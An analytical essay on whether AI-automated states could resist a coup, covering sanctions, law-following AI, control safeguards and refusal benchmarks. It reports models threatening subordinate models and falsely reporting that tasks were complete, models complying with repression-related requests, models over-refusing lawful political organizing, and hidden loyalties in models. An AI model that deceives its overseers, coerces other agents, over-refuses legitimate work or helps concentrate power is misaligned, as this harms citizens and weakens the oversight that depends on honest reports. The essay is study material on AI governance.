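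The ruler may also learn less than he thinks. Local officials report whatever will please their superiors, and frightened citizens hide their views from the AI that monitors them. Eddie Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* calls this concealment by citizens the "authoritarian data problem". His earlier paper on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", quoted by Marginal Revolution, found that censorship systems lose the most accuracy in a crisis, when people reveal what they really think. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) says that human reviewers still make the final judgment on ambiguous posts. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, hopes that the cost of these reviewers will strain the system.

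Anastasopoulos and Lian correctly say that better AI cannot remove the trade-off between the two kinds of error, but it could make the trade-off much less severe. Suppose a second system, also 99 percent accurate, investigates everyone the first one flags. If its errors are independent of the first system's, about 100 innocent people remain, along with 9.8 of the ten real threats. Human detectives could not look closely at 10,000 people, but AI investigators might do so cheaply. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because an innocent person who looks suspicious to one system often looks suspicious to another.

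Grievances also do less damage to a ruler with automated police, because machines have no relatives among the people in custody. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, street cameras in Iran did not prevent the uprising of January 2026, in which millions of people marched across all 31 provinces. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. This is good evidence that cameras do not produce consent, but also that a government can survive a failure of surveillance if its forces obey orders. A ruler whose machines would shoot on command would not have needed the militias.

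A false picture of the country is harder to fix with force. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) reports that Beijing hopes cameras will give its leaders a direct view that local officials cannot distort. But leaders can watch people without understanding them. In 2024, tens of thousands of students in Henan took up cycling 65 kilometers to Kaifeng at night, and the rides' popularity shocked the authorities even though they had been watching for weeks. A coup leader could misjudge a real protest in the same way, though he would have more time to recover if he could count on his police to obey.

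### Manufactured support and isolated opponents

AI may also help a ruler prevent opposition from forming. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labor of surveillance. In the formal model Dragu and Lupu built for *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2023), technology can help both protesters and governments. They found that new technology may strengthen authoritarian control because it helps governments act before people can mobilize.

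Weber describes a hypothetical case in which a police officer tells an AI system to make sure a protest does not happen again. The system identifies everyone who took part, bars them from public transport for two days and restricts where their cars can go. Another AI program writes news stories attacking the protest and sends messages urging the participants' friends and relatives to avoid them. Human officials step in only if something unusual happens. In 2025, Chinese police robots could identify suspicious behavior but not arrest anyone.

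The ruler in this scenario can succeed without anyone believing he is legitimate, as long as he keeps the people who reject him from finding one another. Fake endorsements would also help him. If software deletes public refusals and posts thousands of messages praising the new government, a judge who thinks that government is illegal may conclude that she is almost alone. *Surveillance Silences the Informed* reports an experiment in Kazakhstan that supports the related view that surveillance discourages political speech by signaling that the government can repress people.

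Weber argues that all the robots in the world could not contain the unrest if China's rulers failed to deliver prosperity. This is plausible for robots that cannot make arrests, but less so for reliable machines that can. Carvalho imagines elites with such machines cutting their ties to everyone else and retreating into isolated "palace households". Decades of unpopularity might have little effect on a ruler who lived this way.

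### Money and recognition from abroad

Machines that carry out a junta's orders at home do not give it control of money held abroad. Three days after Myanmar's 2021 coup, its new rulers tried to move about $1 billion that the country's central bank kept at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. According to Reuters' *U.S. blocked Myanmar junta attempt to empty $1 billion New York Fed* (2021), the New York Fed's safeguards blocked the transfer, and American officials then stalled until an executive order let them freeze the money. The generals had already installed a new central bank governor and detained his reformist deputy, but their apparent full control of the central bank did not get them the money.

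Banks have a legal reason to care whether a government is recognized. Under the Federal Reserve's *Section 25B. Jurisdiction of suits*, an American bank holding a foreign state's money is safe from later claims if it pays on the orders of someone whose authority the Secretary of State has recognized. A bank that pays anyone else may later face claims from the lawful government. But another American law, published by govinfo, excuses banks from repaying deposits at a foreign branch when a government there prevents it, even if that government merely holds power in fact.

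Foreign refusal to accept a coup can affect how long its leaders last. *Even Generals Need Friends* (Thyne, Powell and colleagues, 2018) found that international reactions strongly influenced coup leaders' time in office, especially reactions from strong countries and organizations. Governments may condemn weak coups more readily than strong ones, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

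Foreign pressure also works partly through human commanders. The Belfer Center's *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* reports that American pressure apparently persuaded Brazil's generals not to help Jair Bolsonaro stay in power in 2022. In Tunisia, the United States cut military aid slowly and only by half after President Kais Saied's self-coup, and the army continued to back him. If a president's forces were automated, foreign governments would have far fewer generals to persuade.

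Non-recognition also tends to wear off, because neighbors have migrants, rivers and trade to manage and sooner or later deal with whoever controls the other side of the border. Myanmar's UN ambassador was still loyal to Aung San Suu Kyi in September 2026, according to AFP's *Myanmar says UN envoy illegitimate ahead of credentials decision* (2026). But Associated Press' *Leader of Myanmar’s military-backed Govt seeks political legitimacy in Thailand visit* (2026) reports that Min Aung Hlaing had visited China, India and Laos as president by August, though he was still barred from Southeast Asia's regional summits. That month he also signed agreements in Thailand on migrant workers and river water, according to the same report. Malaysia invited him too, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Myanmar’s coup leader-turned-president wins back neighbours despite war* (2026).

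### Example: an unrecognized government with automated police

In this invented case, a president stays in office after his term ends. He and eight associates control automated police and the software that makes government payments. The supreme court declares him a usurper, bank directors refuse his orders, and many foreign governments refuse to recognize him.

The country imports goods worth $1 billion a month and exports $700 million. It has $8 billion in reserves, which would cover the $300 million gap for about 27 months. Foreign banks freeze $6 billion of this, so the remaining $2 billion will last less than seven months. If foreign buyers then stop taking half the exports, the gap grows to $650 million and the money runs out in about three months.

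Most of those imports are food, medicine and fuel for the public, so the threat to him is smaller than it looks. If his machines and his associates need only $100 million of imports a month, the $350 million from his remaining exports can keep them supplied indefinitely, provided he lets everyone else go short. A ruler who needed people to work could not do this for long. Like a long general strike, broad sanctions on a largely automated state may therefore hurt the public well before they hurt the ruler.

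Refusing to sell him particular goods could do more. After Myanmar's coup, the United States restricted exports to its military, according to the South China Morning Post's *Myanmar coup*. If only a few foreign companies made the batteries and chips in the president's police robots, withholding $10 million of parts a month might weaken him more than freezing the $6 billion. He could delay the effect by stockpiling parts, or avoid it if a friendly government supplied them.

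| Refusal | Cost to the president | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| The supreme court declares him a usurper | Foreign banks have legal grounds to refuse him, and his associates have more reason to fear prosecution | Police machines, unless their designers made them check whether orders are lawful |
| Bank directors at home refuse his orders | Delay, if a person still has to approve payments | Payments that his software can make |
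| Foreign banks freeze the reserves | The immediate loss of $6 billion | Income from exports to willing buyers |
| Foreign governments refuse recognition | Harder borrowing, and a rival who can claim the country's assets abroad | Control of the territory |
| Foreign companies refuse parts | Machines that gradually wear out | Machines that still work, and stockpiles |
| Citizens refuse to accept him | Doubts among his associates and foreign partners about whether he will last | Patrols and automatic tax collection |

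None of these refusals would stop the police machines in the first days, when a coup is normally weakest. The freeze on reserves comes closest to having an immediate effect and is the easiest to prepare. A parliament could agree with the banks that hold the country's reserves on who may move the money once a president's term has ended. Such an agreement would be firmer than the advance promises that Sharp and Jenkins seek from foreign governments. According to Free Malaysia Today's *US blocked Myanmar junta attempt to empty US$1 bil Fed account* (2021), safeguards that the New York Fed had set up before Myanmar's coup automatically blocked the generals' transfer.

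## Could AI systems and the people who run them refuse?

Automated police would stop obeying a usurper only if their designers had made them check whether orders were lawful. Some researchers and AI companies want to build such checks into the systems that replace officials and soldiers. A machine "refuses" here when its training or programming stops it from carrying out an order. In the invented finance ministry, for example, payments software could reject the bonus for the colonel's troops because the new minister was not an authorized signatory.

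Human officials often wait to see what their colleagues will do before refusing an order, whereas thousands of copies of one AI model could refuse together without anyone having to go first. But they could also all obey together. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 officials, each with an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 percent. If the officials are replaced by 1,000 copies of a single model that also has a 1 percent chance of exposing the plot, and the copies always respond alike, the overall chance is only 1 percent.

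### What developers' rules say

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic shares Sharp's premise that people seizing power need many others to cooperate, so it wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

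Anthropic limits Claude's non-cooperation to open refusal. Claude may decline a task, but it should not lie, sabotage the work, or resist people who shut it down or retrain it. The deliberate "errors" that Latvia's 1991 plan recommended to officials would break these rules. Claude's constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so a specialized model for a government could follow different rules.

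OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised since. Its red lines rule out using the company's models for mass surveillance, persecution or eroding participation in civic processes, all of which a coup leader might want. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents public feedback as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of AI. OpenAI also opposes concentrating power in a few companies in its 2026 principles, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

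These documents bind the companies only loosely. An article in Lawfare objects that Anthropic's constitution does not set out to protect the ruled by limiting a ruler's power, as a real constitution does. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* calls it a tool for shaping the model rather than a source of legal liability.

### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes legally requiring AI agents to refuse illegal orders. The law would place duties directly on these agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based work as well as human experts. In government and other high-stakes settings, developers would have to design agents to rigorously obey those duties. An agent would serve its employer loyally within the limits of the law.

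O'Keefe and colleagues call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". A human official who breaks the law may face prosecution or a lawsuit. An AI henchman does not fear either, and would obey the law only where breaking it might get its boss into trouble. A law that punishes officials for serving a coup would therefore do little to change its behavior.

In one of their examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's sight. Under American law the prisoner could sue a human warden, but might have nobody to sue if the warden were an AI. They would bar AI agents from certain government jobs unless the developers can show that the agents follow the law.

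The proposal is more practical than it once was because AI systems can now read and reason about laws written in ordinary language. Applying those laws is harder because, as *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out, legislators wrote them for people, and many depend on human concepts such as intent. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) developed the idea further in a workshop report, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, but call it only "plausibly desirable".

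A coup also raises the question of which law an AI system should follow. Thailand's Supreme Court has held that a junta that succeeds in taking power can make law, so a system that deferred to the courts would end up serving the junta. Sharp and Jenkins's rule of applying only pre-coup law would avoid this, but the system would then have to distinguish an illegal new constitution from a lawful one.

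Forethought considers three ways for an AI system to settle such ambiguous cases, and finds a danger in each. Following the intentions of whoever wrote its rules would give that person too much power. Deferring completely to a committee would let the committee stage a coup. If the system relied on its own reading of the rules, it might act on a loophole nobody had foreseen. Forethought mainly advises testing the rules and the AI systems on a huge number of unusual cases before anyone relies on them.

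### Dividing control of the machines

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend combining AI systems that follow the law with ways to keep one person or company from controlling too many of those systems.

| Safeguard | How it would work | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Divided command | Small groups of weapons answer to different officers, or large groups need approval from several officials, perhaps with a court veto | A president may have appointed all the officials |
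| Several suppliers | Different AI developers provide the systems that design and pilot weapons | Two suppliers may depend on the same underlying model |
| Wider access | Legislators from several parties, auditors and company staff can use the same strategic AI as the president and the developer's executives | Good advice does not stop armed robots |
| Oversight | Developers disclose what their systems can do and who uses them, and the law protects whistleblowers | Outsiders need the power to act on what they learn |
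| Off-switch | People can shut weapons down through a mechanism that does not depend on the AI | Whoever holds the switch can also disarm the defenders |

Having several AI suppliers gives only limited protection against a coup. With three equal suppliers, a plotter who secretly controlled one would have a third of the force, which by Davidson's estimate is more than enough to seize power if the rest did nothing. To stop the plotter, the other two-thirds would have to defend the lawful government, which is much more demanding for a machine than refusing to take part.

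Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could suppress an uprising. This is the proposal most useful to civilian-based defense, because soldiers can refuse a coup leader's orders. The army could still use autonomous weapons against an invader.

Another suggestion is that AI systems should alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. Anthropic's constitution largely rules out such reports unless Claude has authorization. This caution is understandable, because a system that often accused people wrongly would do harm, but it also means that Claude could refuse a plotter without anyone else hearing of it.

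### Do AI models refuse in tests?

Few tests examine whether models refuse to help people seize power, and most of those cover much more than coups. For *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andrew Hall tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios based on historical authoritarian methods, including requests to build a mass surveillance system and to spread strategic disinformation. Other AI models scored the responses from 1 to 5, and Hall counted a score of 4 or more as resistance.

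Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. But when Hall asked for a routine change to software plainly built for repression, all five complied almost every time. This is the most worrying result for defense against a coup, because an automated ministry would mostly receive routine tasks.

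Anthropic has since used the test to train and evaluate Claude. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reported improved results for Claude Opus 4.8. Hall wants future scenarios kept secret, since a model may otherwise do well only because it was trained on them.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on 576 requests for help in shifting power. It also included 192 comparison requests that shifted no power but that models tend to refuse for other reasons.

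| Request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1 percent |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5 percent |
| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6 percent |
| The same, from an individual | 13.8 percent |
| The same, from a whole society | 41.3 percent |
| Comparison requests | 20.3 percent |

The models refused most often when a whole society would lose power, which is encouraging. They did not refuse the other 58.7 percent, but not all of these were failures, because the requests named no illegal methods and people often gain power lawfully. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1 percent to 35 percent across models, so a coup leader who could choose a supplier would choose one whose models rarely refuse.

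Martorell and colleagues also found that the odds of refusing a power grab roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. That could slow a coup in which AI agents pass orders to one another. But the models were more willing to help take power from the United States than to help American users take it from others. The tests ran with the models' reasoning switched off, and turning it on might change the results.

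During a coup, people give orders on authority they do not have. A colonel may claim, for example, that the minister has appointed him, and an AI system may be unable to verify this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepts claims of authorization it can't verify somewhat more readily than an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.

AI refusals can also hinder people resisting a coup. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, changing only the place names and the word for the government. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the activity was in China than when it was in a foreign or fictional country. They were also more likely to refuse help with organizing people than with expressing an opinion, even if the organizers supported the government.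 Citizens who relied on such a model to coordinate a defense could lose its help when they needed it.

The problem extends beyond Chinese models. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) that many major models may be spreading governments' restrictions on speech. According to Slashdot's summary, *New Free Speech Concern*, ten commercial models were more than twice as likely to refuse to write criticism of restrictive leaders or governments. Claude declined to make a pamphlet critical of Thailand's king.

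Two related tests are less direct. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) found that authoritarian states could use most of the 17 models tested for foreign influence operations at least some of the time. *AuAu* (2026) found that 17 models agreed substantially with authoritarian statements in psychological questionnaires but expressed such views much less in realistic tasks. Questionnaire answers are therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave when a ministry uses it.

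None of these tests gives a model control of a payments system while two people claim to be the finance minister. In such a test, researchers could send the model the same order with valid authority, with forged authority, and after parliament had declared the sender a usurper. They would need to count both the lawful orders the model refused and the unlawful ones it obeyed.

### Who controls the refusal?

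A company can retrain a model or replace it with one that has fewer limits. Anthropic's developers, for example, have a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards. Hall thinks the head of an AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's limits, and wants rules that restrain those people directly.

An AI system's refusal may still delay a coup. If the payments software refuses and replacing it takes a week and six engineers, the coup leaders cannot pay their troops in the first days, and the engineers have a chance to refuse too. If an unrestricted version is ready to install, the delay may last only an hour. Forethought also argues that many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even removable safeguards could prevent some attempts. That is plausible for an opportunist but less so for a president who has spent years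 preparing a self-coup.

A model might also have a hidden loyalty, behaving lawfully until it can help a particular person. Forethought recommends independent audits, separate teams for different stages of development, and several reviewers for all the code. It cites an experiment in which investigators with access to a model's training data found a hidden objective, but a team that could only question the model did not. A government that buys AI without the right to inspect how the developer trained it would be limited in the same way as the second team.

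Machines that refuse orders can also be dangerous. Hall presents the argument that private companies should not dictate to an elected government which requests are acceptable. A request to streamline content moderation may be ordinary administration or part of a system of repression, and a model often cannot distinguish the two. If police machines wrongly refused lawful orders during a riot, people could die.

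Even a low error rate would also block many lawful orders. If a government issued 100,000 lawful orders a day and its systems wrongly refused 1 percent, they would block 1,000 a day. A system could instead ask a second official to confirm unusual orders, and refuse outright only when the order was clearly illegal or the harm would be hard to reverse. Letting a system take control away from the person giving the orders would be much riskier, because the power to remove a usurper could also be used against a lawful president.

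In an automated government, an AI system that refuses an order may be answering to another AI system. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* describes a test in which one model managed another that refused a task. Anthropic's models neither threatened the subordinate nor lied about the result. All the other models made threats, and Grok and Gemini also falsely reported that the task was complete.

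### When technology workers have refused

The people who build and operate AI systems can also refuse. The known cases mostly concern military contracts and company disputes rather than coups.

| Case | Refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned | Google did not renew the contract, but other companies took on the work |
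| Israel, 2023 | 37 of 40 reserve pilots in one squadron said they would miss a training day over a plan to weaken the courts | After wider refusals, mass protests and a strike, the government paused the plan, then passed part of it, which the Supreme Court struck down |
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive | Altman returned within five days, and most of the board left |
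| Google, 2024 | Employees held sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with Israel | Google dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract |

OpenAI's employees had unusual leverage because nearly all of them signed, their skills were scarce, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. But they used it to defeat the board meant to oversee the chief executive. Solidarity among AI lab staff therefore does not guarantee that they will resist a leader who is concentrating power. The Israeli pilots are closer to what civilian-based defense needs, since the air force could not quickly train replacements.

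Companies can refuse too. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Hall, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called this an attempt to "seize veto power" over military decisions. The government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said kept similar limits. As with Project Maven, one company's refusal had limited effect because another could supply the service.

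Data-center technicians and chip workers have less of a record of political refusal. When thousands of Samsung workers went on strike over pay in 2024, the company said production was unaffected.

### What would these workers prepare?

Sharp and Jenkins's program would have to name the exact tasks each group should refuse, as it does for civil servants.

| Group | What they would refuse | What they would prepare | Main limit |
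|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | Removing safeguards, or training a model to obey one person | Approval by two separate teams, a conditional pledge and a protected channel to legislators | Executives may have other engineers, or AI, to do the work |
| Data-center workers | Giving usurpers access to computers, and repairing systems used for repression | A list of lawful customers, and instructions for keeping hospitals and water systems running | Most systems keep running for some time |
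| Chip and parts suppliers | Shipments, replacement parts and technical support | Contracts that suspend service after an agreed trigger | Stockpiles and other suppliers |
| Military operators | Launching, arming or repairing machines for use against the lawful government | An oath, drills with improper orders and a second official who must confirm domestic use | Severe punishment, and commanders who can select loyal crews |

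Each group would need triggers for refusal set in advance, since a technician in a data center is poorly placed to decide whether a president's emergency decree is lawful. Suppliers abroad would also need their own governments' agreement, because otherwise an export office might order them to keep shipping.

A conditional pledge could help engineers act together. They might promise to refuse certain work once two-thirds of their colleagues had promised the same. A lawyer or a union could keep the names secret until then. Supporting the engineers would also be much easier than supporting Myanmar's strikers, because there are so few of them. A fund of $30 million could pay 300 engineers $100,000 each to cover three months without work.

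Drills could test whether the arrangements work. A company might send its staff an improper request in the chief executive's name to remove a model's safeguards, then see who asks for the second approval. An army could run a similar test with an improper order to deploy drones around parliament. Workers would have to secure these arrangements while their employers still depend on them. Forethought wants laboratory employees to keep influence over development even after AI can replace them, but by then they would need a legal right to that influence because walking out would no longer put pressure on their employers.
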